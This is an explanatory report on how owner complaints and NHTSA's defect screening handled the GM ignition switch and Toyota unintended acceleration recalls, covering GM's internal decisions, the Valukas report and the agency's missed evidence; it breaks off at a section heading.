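# Owner Complaints Before the GM Ignition Switch and Toyota Unintended Acceleration Recalls, and Their Lessons for AI Developers

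## How an owner's complaint can lead to a recall

In the United States, anyone who thinks a car is unsafe can complain to its maker or to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that can require vehicle recalls. Such complaints came in for years before two very large sets of recalls, by General Motors (GM) in 2014 and by Toyota from 2007 to 2010. Some GM owners had named the faulty part more than eight years before the company recalled it. At Toyota, a few reports of real mechanical faults were mixed in with many more that NHTSA eventually attributed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. AI developers now face a similar problem in sorting the messages their users send them.

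A light knock from the driver's knee could turn the key in GM's defective ignition switch out of the "run" position. This caused a moving stall, in which the engine shuts off while the car is being driven, and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA's parent department. Fortune (2015) reported about 2.6 million cars worldwide. The audit's figure probably includes GM's later ignition recalls of other models. The first complaints in the audit's timeline date from 2003, almost eleven years before the recall.

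GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths. Its compensation fund, under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, had approved 114 death claims by June 12, 2015, and the fund's final report, released on December 10, 2015, listed 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The fund accepted these 399 claims out of 4,343, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The 124 deaths are based on claims paid rather than on engineers tracing crashes to the switch. The fund did no technical evaluations and disregarded drivers' own negligence, according to Autoblog (2015), and 61 percent of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as drunk driving or an unworn seat belt, so some of those people might have died even with a sound switch. The count also excludes deaths for which families never filed a claim.

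Toyota's recalls concerned unintended acceleration, meaning any acceleration the driver did not purposely cause. One mechanical fault was pedal entrapment, in which a floor mat or trim panel holds the accelerator down after the driver lifts off. The other was friction inside the pedal assembly, which made the pedal stick or return slowly. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million US vehicles for the two faults in 2009 and 2010, according to DOT Office of Inspector General (2016), after a much smaller recall of floor mats in 2007. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints alleging 93 deaths. In its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), NHTSA traced only one of those crashes to the vehicle. It also traced one fatal crash that had not been the subject of a complaint. Floor mats had trapped the pedal in both crashes.

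How long complaints preceded the Toyota recalls depends on which complaints are counted. In *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles*, Kirchhoff and Peterman (2010) told Congress that NHTSA had hundreds of complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas going back at least to 2000. But NHTSA first learned of the long, high-speed incidents that turned out to involve floor mats in 2006, about a year before the first mat recall. Many of the other complainants suspected electronic throttle control, which uses a sensor and a computer instead of a cable to link the accelerator pedal to the engine. Several filed defect petitions, which are formal requests from the public for an NHTSA investigation. Of the eight Toyota inquiries NHTSA opened from 2003 to 2009, six began wholly or partly with a petition, and none of those ended in a recall. Agency staff started the other two on their own initiative,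 and both ended in recalls.

| Year | GM, from DOT Office of Inspector General | Toyota, from NHTSA and Kirchhoff and Peterman |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Owners report Saturn Ions stalling on highways, one after the driver's knee hit the keys | NHTSA denies a petition about older Lexus sedans |
| 2004 | Owners report Ion air bags that failed to open in frontal crashes | NHTSA investigates throttle electronics in the Camry and Lexus ES300, then closes the case |
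| 2005 | Chevrolet Cobalt owners report stalls; the air bags fail to open in a fatal Cobalt crash in July | Another petition blames the electronic throttle; NHTSA later denies it |
| 2007 | An NHTSA panel decides in November not to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and Ion | NHTSA opens a case on the Lexus ES350 in March; Toyota recalls 55,000 floor mats in September |
| 2009 | NHTSA examines another fatal Cobalt crash | Toyota recalls 26,501 Sienna minivans in January; a Lexus crash near San Diego kills four in August; Toyota recalls 3.8 million vehicles over trapped pedals in October |
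| 2010 | An NHTSA screener reconsiders the 2007 proposal and drops it | In January Toyota adds 1.1 million vehicles for trapped pedals and recalls 2.3 million for sticking ones |
| 2014 | GM announces the recall in February and widens it twice by the end of March | |

### From the dealer to the recall

In June 2005 the owner of a new Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to GM customer service because her car had shut off three times while she was driving. She had gone to the dealer first, as most owners do, and the service manager had reproduced the fault by bumping the gadget on her keychain with his knee. The dealer gave her a GM bulletin about the problem, but she was not satisfied. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote, and she sent NHTSA a copy of the letter.

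The two copies were handled differently because of the TREAD Act (Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation), which Congress passed in 2000 after a series of deaths involving Firestone tires. Until then, NHTSA had relied heavily on complaints that owners sent it directly, roughly a tenth as many as the carmakers received. The act requires makers to send NHTSA early warning reports every quarter. For consumer complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, these reports give only totals, sorted by model and component. A letter like the Cobalt owner's therefore adds one to a total, and NHTSA has to ask the maker if it wants to know what the owner wrote.

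In addition to totals, makers must report each claim or notice of a death or injury individually. They must also send copies of non-dealer field reports, which are their own records of reported failures. NHTSA staff consider field reports the most useful part of the system because a technician or company engineer may already have looked at the car. The totals are much weaker evidence because the regulations provide 24 codes for a vehicle that may have 15,000 components, and the maker picks the code. ODI staff told the auditors that a maker could file a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system.

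NHTSA records each complaint on a standard form, the Vehicle Owner Questionnaire (VOQ), which lists the make, model, year and affected part and describes what happened in the owner's own words. Owners can fill it in online or dictate it over a hotline. The agency removes names and posts the complaint in a public database. Staff of the Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), the part of NHTSA that looks for defects, then screen it. They discard complaints about upholstery or road surfaces and look for others similar to those that remain. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that in 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed a closer look, and opened 37 investigations.

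A screener who sees a pattern gathers the related complaints, crash reports and early warning data into an investigation proposal, and ODI's managers decide whether to take it up. NHTSA now ranks these proposals on a color-coded grid. One axis combines how badly the fault could hurt someone with whether a typical driver would notice it coming, and the other has five levels of frequency. A fault that can kill with little or no warning is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one. A fault that a driver would notice, and that would cause only moderate injury, stays green through the third level. The grid is sensible in design, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 recommendations for getting the agency to use its method fully.

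The Cobalt owner's letter got no further than screening. ODI staff later said that nobody there had discussed the ignition switch defect before GM announced the recall.

Complaints about the 2007 Lexus ES350 did lead to a recall. ODI had five, alleging three crashes and seven injuries, when it opened a preliminary evaluation in March 2007. At this stage the agency writes to the manufacturer to ask for the complaints it has received, along with warranty claims, crash reports and technical documents on the suspect part. If the answers don't settle the matter and the manufacturer has not offered a recall, ODI moves to an engineering analysis, in which it can test components, inspect vehicles, survey owners and ask other manufacturers about comparable parts. ODI began that analysis for the Lexus in August 2007, after a fatal crash in a related Toyota Camry, and Toyota recalled the floor mats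 the next month. Few cases move so quickly, and NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* now gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for an engineering analysis.

When a maker still refuses, a panel of NHTSA experts reviews the evidence and the agency sends a letter requesting a recall. According to NHTSA slides, the next steps are an initial decision that a defect exists, a public meeting, a final decision by the agency's head, and an order, which the maker can contest in federal court. Makers usually recall the vehicles themselves before NHTSA orders it, often under pressure. Even without a request from NHTSA, a maker must notify the agency within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. It must then tell owners and provide a free remedy.

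### What NHTSA has to prove

The possibility of a court fight shapes the earlier stages because NHTSA would bear the burden of proof. It must show that a defect exists and that the defect is related to safety. The statute's definition of a defect is circular, as it includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". In practice, NHTSA has to prove that a substantial number of failures have occurred in ordinary use, or are likely to, and that they pose an unreasonable risk of crashes, injury or death. A sticking accelerator meets this test, but peeling paint, a broken radio and excessive oil consumption do not, as the agency explains to owners in *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*.

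Courts have looked at how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the car's safe operation depends on it. Kirchhoff and Peterman add that if a defect makes drivers lose control, the law presumes that the risk is unreasonable, but NHTSA must still prove that a defect caused the loss of control, and even many complaints alleging it are not enough. At GM the argument was mostly about risk, because company staff regarded a stall in a moving car as an inconvenience. With Toyota, nobody doubted that a runaway car was dangerous, and the argument was over whether most of the cars in question were defective.

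NHTSA's lawyers told the auditors that the agency must establish severity in every case, and then either frequency or a root cause. The agency therefore doesn't need to know why a part fails if there are many similar failures, and it can rely on a small number if the cause is clear. The Toyota Sienna investigation of 2008 began with one owner complaint and one field report. Investigators learned that a trim panel on the center console could trap the accelerator if someone had left out a plastic clip during a repair, and after that they had little need for more complaints. This is also why NHTSA sets no number of complaints that triggers an investigation.

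### Why a complaint is hard to read

Owners know what happened to them but seldom know which part failed. The woman with the Cobalt was unusual because she had watched a mechanic reproduce the fault. In another complaint from the same month, the owner reported only that a crash had destroyed a 2005 Cobalt and injured one person, and that the air bags had not opened. A bad ignition switch could explain that, but so could a bad air bag sensor, or a side impact in which the front air bags were not supposed to open. The owner did not mention where the car was hit or whether it had left the road, and without those details ODI could not tell whether the air bags should have opened.

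The owner also picks the component under which the complaint is filed. In 2015 the online form offered 18 categories, without definitions, and allowed up to three choices. ODI's first-line screener estimated that 50 to 75 percent of complaints named the wrong part, and that about a quarter contained too little information to show whether there was a safety problem. For example, a driver whose key has slipped out of position might reasonably blame the engine, the electrical system, the steering or the air bags, depending on which one failed. A count by component would then spread complaints about one defect over four categories.

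Unintended acceleration has no category of its own. Owners have used such language to describe an uneven idle, odd cruise control behavior, a sudden lunge in a parking lot, and miles of driving at full throttle with the brakes burning out. They may also be describing pedal misapplication, which is pressing the accelerator by mistake instead of the brake, or pressing both. A driver who does this usually believes her foot was on the brake and will say so in her complaint, which will read much like one from a driver whose throttle failed.

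Small details in a driver's account can distinguish a stuck pedal from a driver pressing the wrong one. Many of the Lexus owners in 2007 said they had pressed the accelerator on purpose and the car had stayed at full power after they lifted their foot. Drivers in the typical parking lot case said the car surged as they braked. NHTSA took the first kind of account as a sign of a stuck pedal and the second, in most cases, as a sign that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Critics who suspected the electronics disputed the second interpretation.

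An event data recorder, a device in the car that stores a few seconds of data around a crash, can sometimes settle the question. The data may include pedal use. In the fatal Cobalt crash of July 2005, GM's records showed that the ignition had been in the "accessory" position. NHTSA did not receive its first device for reading Toyota's recorders until March 2010, after Toyota had announced the recalls. Until then, investigators looking at Toyotas had to rely on the wreck, the scene, the repair history and what people remembered.

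## Why General Motors treated stalling cars as an inconvenience

People at GM had experienced ignition switch failures in cars they were driving, and they knew roughly what was wrong with the part. They decided that the problem did not matter very much, and the company did not reverse that decision until 2014.

The fullest account of how this happened is the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired in March 2014. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. His law firm, Jenner & Block, was GM's outside counsel, according to Insurance Journal (2014), and in 2015 he was one of GM's attorneys in its criminal settlement. That settlement produced another detailed account, a statement of facts that GM admitted was true and that prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's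 *Verified Complaint* (2015).

### How a loose switch disabled the air bags

An ignition switch holds the key in position with a spring that pushes a small plunger into a notch, and the driver has to overcome the spring to turn the key. GM's specification called for at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to move the key from "run" to "accessory". A force of five newtons, about the weight of half a liter of water, produces that much torque three centimeters from the axis. The switches in the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt turned with even less torque because their plungers were too short. The key's head also had a slot instead of a round hole, so the key ring could slide to one end, where a heavy ring or a bump from a knee had more leverage.

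When the key slipped to "accessory" and the engine stopped, the driver could still steer and brake, but with more effort. The module that fires the air bags also lost power, so they would not deploy if the car stalled at highway speed and then hit a tree. Weinstein and Wild explain in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study* that GM designed the system this way so that air bags would not injure people sitting in a parked car.

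### Reports from GM's own drivers

The supplier, Delphi, tested early versions of the switch in 2001 and early 2002 and repeatedly scored the torque "Not OK". Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the part, approved the switch anyway. Bringing the torque up to specification might have strained other components of the switch, raised its cost and delayed production. He wrote to Delphi that he was "tired of the switch from hell". In March 2002 he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt.

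Customers began reporting trouble almost as soon as the Ion went on sale. GM employees who drove early Ions and Cobalts also reported stalls, and some worked out that the key was turning too easily. GM would have given its staff 80 to 90 early Cobalts to drive, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The people Valukas interviewed remembered no reports of problems from that fleet, but the program's quality manager, Joseph Taylor, had himself experienced a stall while driving and considered it a matter of convenience. In November 2004, engineers working on the high-performance Cobalt SS told DeGiorgio that it had stalled on the test track.

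Gary Altman, the Cobalt's program engineering manager, bumped the key with his knee during a test drive on October 29, 2004, and the engine died, according to a lawsuit by the law firm Beasley Allen (2014). GM's later recall slides, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2014), list a problem report from the same day about a key that turned too easily and might turn while driving. Staff closed the report without action under a code meaning "part met requirements", although Delphi's tests had shown that the switch did not. Comparing the measured torque with the specification would have given staff a reason to keep the report open, regardless of how serious they considered stalls.

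In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries, held over five years, into changing the switch or the key on new cars. One committee that considered the problem had members from across the vehicle's systems so that somebody would notice if a fault in one system affected another, but nobody pointed out the air bags. Valukas found that a presentation to that committee on March 1, 2005, offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch itself.

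GM closed the inquiry that month. Its engineers had concluded that each fix would take too long, cost too much and still leave some chance of the key turning, so none was "an acceptable business case". The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager thought GM should fix the problem regardless of cost, because a sudden loss of power steering and power brakes could be dangerous. His view did not prevail, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

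While the inquiry was still open, GM sent dealers a notice about the 2005 Cobalt and its Canadian twin, the Pontiac Pursuit. In it, GM named the low torque as the cause and a "stall" as a possible result. Its only remedy was to have dealers advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM did not send the notice to owners, but it was probably the bulletin that the Cobalt owner received from her dealer in June 2005.

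A brand quality manager opened another inquiry in May 2005, after a customer complained that the ignition "will turn off while driving". He noted that GM was already having to buy back Cobalts. This time the engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key head with a hole, starting with the 2007 Cobalt, but then changed their minds. GM didn't introduce the new key until the 2010 model year, by which time one engineer was joking that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea". Making the change for the 2007 model would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shutoffs.

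### Reproducing the fault without fixing it

Journalists reviewing the new Cobalt also had their engines shut off. One of the reviews prompted two GM safety executives to try to reproduce the problem in June 2005. This was apparently the test that Insurance Journal describes, in which a product safety team tried to replicate drivers' complaints in a company parking lot. The executives found that a knee could easily turn the car off, but a slow drive around a parking lot is a poor way to judge what a stall is like on a highway.

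Their finding did not change how GM classified the problem. The company acknowledged in a press statement that a driver could cut the engine "in rare cases" by bumping the key, and it repeated the advice about key rings. When reporters asked further, GM said it did not consider this a safety concern. A columnist at the *Cleveland Plain Dealer* thought it was "pretty funny to hear somebody pretend" that accidentally turning off the engine was not a safety issue.

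GM did not recall the Cobalt after a test reproduced its stalling, and it dismissed a complaint about the Chevrolet Impala because engineers could not reproduce the stall. Laura Andres, a GM employee, was driving a pre-production Impala, which had a related ignition problem, when it stalled in 2005, and she warned colleagues by email. Engineers could not make the car stall, so they gave it back to her, apparently unchanged, according to WHYY's *GM worker warned company of switch problem in 2005*. DeGiorgio replied to her that he had recently driven an Impala without the problem. GM's investigators found her email in April 2014, and that June the company recalled 3.4 million cars.

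GM also had a group, Product Investigations, whose job was to look for safety problems in cars already on the road. It began a month-long investigation of the Cobalt in the summer of 2005. Its engineers presented the stalling problem at a weekly meeting that was the first step toward a recall, and those at the meeting decided that stalling was not a safety concern.

Later that year GM replaced the dealer notice with a formal service bulletin that covered more models. Dealers could now give a complaining customer a small insert that turned the slot in the key head into a hole. But the bulletin dropped the word "stall", so dealers who searched for the word customers naturally used would not find the bulletin. The senior manager of Product Investigations had ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. GM eventually recalled more than two million vehicles, but only about 430 customers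 had received the insert by 2014.

### What the label decided

In 2004 GM's engineers classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue. That label determined how much money and attention the problem would get. GM employees consistently told Valukas that cost should play no part in deciding whether or how to fix a safety problem, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*. Fixing a convenience problem, however, had to be worth the cost. The performance manager who thought GM should ignore the cost was therefore also arguing that the stalls should be classed as a safety problem.

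GM's way of assigning costs discouraged big repairs. Staff who wanted a change that affected several models became responsible for the expense in all of them, and the same switch was in the Ion, the Cobalt and several less popular cars. GM was also cutting costs hard in those years, and engineers had more work and fewer colleagues. Valukas wrote that the decision not to call the stalls a safety issue "directly impacted the level of urgency" (quoted in MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014).

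No committee changed the "inconvenience" label between 2004 and 2006. Valukas said the switch passed through an "astonishing number of committees", as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), and he found it nearly impossible to identify anyone who had made the decision. Each group could reasonably assume that an earlier one had considered safety. Employees also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan but nobody carried it out. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, which made it even harder for later groups to find out why earlier ones had not acted.

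Valukas told the Senate, in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), that the engineers argued about cost because they had failed to see a safety defect. In the admitted facts, too, that failure came before the arguments about cost. Budget pressure may also have made it more attractive to label stalling an inconvenience in the first place, since that label was cheaper. This would be difficult to prove, because an engineer who talks himself into believing that a problem is minor will leave much the same emails as one who never thought it serious.

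### The stall and the air bags

General Motors labeled stalling an inconvenience because its engineers made two mistakes. They thought a driver whose engine had stopped could still control the car and steer it to the side of the road, and they did not realize that the switch also turned off the air bags.

The belief that drivers could control a stalled car had some basis, since cars stall for many reasons, often harmlessly, and NHTSA had agreed with GM that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. But this did not settle whether it was safe for a Cobalt to lose its engine and power steering without warning on a highway. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote in a letter to Valukas that GM had lost a federal case in 1976 over engines that quit on the road. In May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, GM had recalled some Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys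 because an electrical fault could make them stall. GM warned in the recall notice that a crash could follow "without prior warning". During the investigation of those vehicles, NHTSA had given GM a survey in which all 76 owners called stalling a safety hazard.

GM contradicted its own position on the Cobalt again in March 2010, when it recalled the car for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The faulty ignition switch also cut off power steering, along with other systems. Nine days after the recall, a 29-year-old woman died in a crash of her 2005 Cobalt in Georgia. The ignition was in the "accessory" position, and her family argued that she had lost control of the car, not that an air bag should have opened.

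The mistake about the air bags was harder for anyone outside GM to correct. An owner whose car stalled and coasted to a stop had no reason to think about air bags, and an owner who had crashed would probably complain about them but might not know what position the key had been in. Even the performance manager who argued for a repair had not thought of the air bags. Yet some GM employees had understood since 2001 that the air bag module would shut down if the key moved out of "run". GM's dealer notice of February 2005 warned of "Loss of Electrical Systems", which included the module, so someone could have caught the mistake by asking what else lost power when the engine did.

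Valukas put most weight on this failure to understand how the car worked. The Center for Auto Safety objected that treating the defect as an air bag problem limited the number of victims and GM's liability. The group's emphasis on stalling seems right, at least on the question of delay. If GM had recalled the cars for stalling in 2005, a stronger switch would also have kept the air bags working, even if nobody at the company had yet linked the two problems. The owners' complaints described the stalls plainly and were enough to justify that recall.

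### The crashes and the replacement switch

Reports that air bags had failed to open reached GM separately from the complaints about stalls. In July 2004, a mother of three died in a 2004 Ion, and a passenger in another Ion died that November. The Ion's module stopped recording when it lost power, so its data did not help investigators. The Cobalt's module could still record after losing power, and in several fatal crashes it recorded the ignition as "accessory" or "off". By the spring of 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper and researchers at Indiana University had both linked one of these crashes to the switch.

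GM had assigned an air bag engineer to track these Cobalt crashes that spring but had given him no deadline. GM's investigators were confused that the trouble seemed to stop with the 2008 model year. If all the cars had the same ignition switch, as the part number indicated, the switch could not easily explain the difference.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a longer plunger for the ignition switch, which made the key much harder to turn. He directed that the part keep its old number, which went against accepted practice at GM. Cars therefore had different switches under the same part number, and nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them. Weinstein and Wild, drawing on Valukas's report, write that DeGiorgio documented nothing and told no one. But the Department of Justice found that GM had documented the change internally and that other engineers knew of it, and it cites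 a March 2007 note recording that he had increased the torque. So GM's investigators could have found the change in the company's own files. When they asked DeGiorgio about it in 2012, he said he had made no relevant change. According to Fortune's (2014) account of the Valukas report, he also said he did not recall the early warranty data on stalls.

GM's lawyers came close to the explanation before its safety investigators did. In early 2011 an engineer told them that a fatal crash in Tennessee involved an "anomaly" in which the ignition read "off" and the air bag module powered down. A jury might have awarded punitive damages, and GM settled the case three months later without repairing any other cars. The lawyers also called the safety investigators to a meeting that July, where the engineer who had been tracking the Cobalt crashes showed photographs of three of the worst. The senior manager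 of Product Investigations had called the problem "ugly" before the meeting. His group assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by the following March, when the lawyers called another meeting.

Two weeks later a group of engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, so they got a fish scale from a bait and tackle shop and measured the force needed to turn it. An electrical engineer then searched GM's files, found the old complaints about loose keys and the 2005 bulletin, and told his boss the next day that the switch was probably to blame. A more careful study in May 2012 confirmed that most of the switches from the 2003 to 2007 model years were below specification.

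GM now had good evidence that a known defect was disabling air bags, but it did not recall the cars for another 20 months. Before telling NHTSA, managers wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a full explanation of why later cars were different. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why there had been no recall. Colleagues replied that the engineers were working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done what it could.

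The explanation for the later cars came from the Georgia lawsuit. In April 2013 the family's attorney showed DeGiorgio x-rays of an early switch and a later one, with plungers of clearly different lengths. He denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference. GM then hired an outside expert and paused its own investigation while he worked. The expert confirmed the finding in July. GM's outside counsel advised settling, warning that a jury might believe that GM "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years", and GM paid $5 million to settle.

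The switch entered GM's formal recall process on November 5, 2013. Two days later, GM told NHTSA that it reached a decision an average of 13 days after an issue entered that process. The decision on the switch took 87 days. The executives responsible for it met on December 17 and asked for more study. Valukas found that nobody told them about the deaths at that meeting. On January 31, 2014, they approved a recall of the Cobalt and two related Pontiacs. GM added the Ion only after the press criticized its omission.

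### Whether GM hid the defect

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said Valukas had uncovered neither a corporate conspiracy to hide the defect nor any sign that employees had traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. GM's classification of stalling as an inconvenience helps explain the finding about cost. Its engineers rejected a repair that cost less than a dollar a car, but by their own account they were weighing that cost against convenience, so nobody at the company had to weigh it against lives.

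The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the Valukas report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" that blamed incompetent engineers, lawyers and middle managers. The group said that GM had two designs for the switch in 2001, one with a short plunger and one with the long plunger that DeGiorgio adopted in 2006, and that Valukas had interviewed nobody about why GM chose the short one. That is a serious gap because this choice created the defect.

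The group also criticized Valukas for setting aside 2,004 claims of death or injury in the recalled models that GM had reported to NHTSA. These claims cover crashes of every kind, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the switch harmed. But the claim files might have shown how GM classified individual deaths. After an Ion stalled in 2004 and floodwater swept a mother and her four-year-old daughter off the road, GM listed the component involved as "Engine and Engine Cooling".

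The criminal settlement of September 2015 supports Valukas's account of the early years more than his account of the later ones. Prosecutors accepted that the engineers in 2004 and 2005 did not believe the stalls were a safety problem. Even then, a manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin so that NHTSA would not notice it. He may have thought stalls were harmless and wanted to avoid an argument, but he evidently knew the regulator might disagree.

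GM admitted that after the spring of 2012 it had failed to disclose a deadly defect, and that some of its staff had deliberately kept the switch out of the normal recall process. This is hard to reconcile with Barra's summary, unless "conspiracy" means a plan by the company's leaders. Valukas had told the Senate that it was up to government officials, and perhaps courts, to decide whether anyone was criminally responsible.

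### Penalties and dismissals

GM dismissed 15 employees after the report, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer, and disciplined five more. In May 2014 it agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days (NHTSA, 2014). To settle with prosecutors, GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor for three years. In return, the government deferred charges that GM had concealed the defect from NHTSA and committed wire fraud. The fraud charge arose partly because dealers had sold about 800 used cars with the bad switch under GM's certification that the ignition was safe. On the same day as the settlement, GM announced that it would spend $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits, according to the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*.

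Prosecutors charged no individuals. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect, so prosecutors had to show that the conduct broke some other law. "We apply the laws as we find them," US attorney Preet Bharara told reporters, according to Courthouse News.

By June 2014, GM had changed the classification that had delayed the repair. Barra told a House committee that month that the company would treat any unexpected vehicle shutdown as a safety concern, without waiting for a clear link to emerge, according to The Truth About Cars' *Barra Returns To Face Congress Post-Valukas Report* (2014).

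## How the US safety agency handled the GM complaints

While GM was calling the stalls an inconvenience, NHTSA was collecting much of the same evidence from owners, GM's reports and crash investigators working for the agency. By the summer of 2007, its staff had documents linking the ignition switch to air bags that failed to open. That November they turned down a proposal to investigate the air bags, and they never investigated the switch.

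Most of the evidence on how NHTSA handled the complaints comes from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), for which auditors interviewed the agency's screeners and watched them work. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and February 7, 2014, when GM notified the agency of the recall. Most had nothing to do with the ignition. Only 72 of the 9,266 mentioned an injury, and three mentioned a death.

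Counts of the complaints about stalling vary widely. The New York Times reviewed nearly 8,000 complaints about the recalled cars, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Feds Ignored Complaints about GM Defect That Led to 13 Deaths* (2014). It found 267, or about two a month, about cars that had suddenly shut off while moving, according to Fox News' *Feds reportedly failed to investigate reports of GM vehicle shutdowns*. CBS News described one complaint in which a 2005 Cobalt died on a highway with a woman and her four-year-old son inside, and a larger vehicle almost hit them from behind. The Times later reported more than 2,000 complaints about stalling, in an investigation that The Bulletin reprinted as *Auto safety agency has history of missteps*. That figure presumably includes many stalls with other causes.

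GM's staff made the narrowest count of complaints for *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a set of slides for the executives deciding on the recall. They looked for complaints to NHTSA in which the car had stored no fault code and had restarted at once, as it would if the key had slipped. They found 53, of which 28 were about the Cobalt, 14 about the Chevrolet HHR and 11 about the Saturn Ion. That is few for a decade of driving, but NHTSA can act on a small number of failures if the cause is clear, and several of these owners had described it.

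### Complaints and reports under the wrong codes

In September 2003 the driver of a new Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour on a freeway. ODI's contractors filed the complaint in the office's database under "Unknown or Other" and headlight switches. A search of the database's ignition switch category would not have found it.

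GM also used different codes for similar failures. In March 2005 the company sent NHTSA a field report from an employee whose Cobalt had stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder. The employee had concluded that a slight knock to the key could stop the engine. GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". Two years later another employee reported that a Pontiac Solstice had turned off several times in the same way, and GM filed that report under "Electrical". A version of GM's service bulletin about the loose key reached the database in February 2007 under "Steering".

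The "engine" and "electrical" codes were both defensible, since none of the 24 codes in the regulations is for the ignition. ODI could have told carmakers which to use, but its analysts declined to advise on codes even when a company asked. They also knew that some carmakers worded reports to avoid a code, for example by describing a "strange odor" so that they would not have to file a fire as a fire.

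From 2003 through 2013, GM submitted about 15,600 non-dealer field reports on the recalled models and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. A screener could hardly have read everything GM sent, so staff had to rely on codes and software to find the important reports. A wrong or inconsistent code could therefore hide a report even when its text was clear.

But bad coding cannot explain how the agency handled the complaints that named the switch. The Cobalt owner who wrote to NHTSA in June 2005 had found the cause and told the agency. In September, another owner wrote that the "ignition shuts off while driving". In November, a third complained of a defective ignition switch. His dealer had taken a key off his key chain and advised him to watch where he put his knee. In December, a fourth reported that brushing the key chain had turned off the car three times. Until 2013, ODI didn't require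 screeners to note why they set a complaint aside, so the office cannot fully explain what became of these four.

### The trooper's report

A state trooper linked a Cobalt's ignition switch to its air bag failure using mostly public information. In October 2006, the 2005 Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and hit trees, killing two teenage girls. Keith Young, the trooper who reconstructed the crash, found the ignition in the "accessory" position and the air bags undeployed. He searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts that had turned off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. He also found GM's bulletin to dealers. In a report dated February 14, 2007, he concluded that the key had probably slipped because it turned too easily, and that this had kept the air bags from deploying.

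GM had an electronic copy of Trooper Young's report in 2007, but none of the engineers who investigated the switch recalled seeing it before 2014, according to MPR News. In a May 2007 letter, NHTSA's ODI asked GM for details of fatal crashes the company had reported (NHTSA, 2007), and GM sent it Young's report in June. GM had coded the crash as involving none of the vehicle systems on NHTSA's list, although Young had written about both the ignition switch and the air bags.

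Two people at ODI reviewed the file. An analyst of early warning data left the ignition position out of his notes. An air bag investigator recorded it, but he decided the air bags had failed to open because of the long delay between the car's first impact and its last. Neither noted the trooper's explanation.

NHTSA had also paid for its own study of the crash through its special crash investigations program, which is separate from ODI and hires contractors to examine individual crashes in depth. A team from Indiana University did the study and listed movement of the ignition switch just before impact as a possible reason the air bags had lost power. The program's staff told the auditors that they sent the report to ODI in April 2007, but ODI said its staff had not reviewed it.

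NHTSA's acting head, David Friedman, gave a different account to the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2014. He said the agency had reviewed two special crash reports in 2007 and found them inconclusive. He may have been referring to a preliminary version of the Wisconsin report, which was in ODI's files from December 2006. In that version, the contractor noted the ignition position and was still investigating it. Friedman, who had joined NHTSA only in 2013, also agreed with a congressman that the agency had had no specific information directly linking the switch to the air bags. The trooper's report contained such information, although it was one officer's inference from one crash, not engineering proof.

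ODI's staff could have done what Young did. He started from the key's odd position and looked for anything that might explain it. ODI's air bag specialists were looking for reasons air bags fail, and a complaint about a stall would not have seemed relevant to them unless they already suspected the ignition.

### The November 2007 decision

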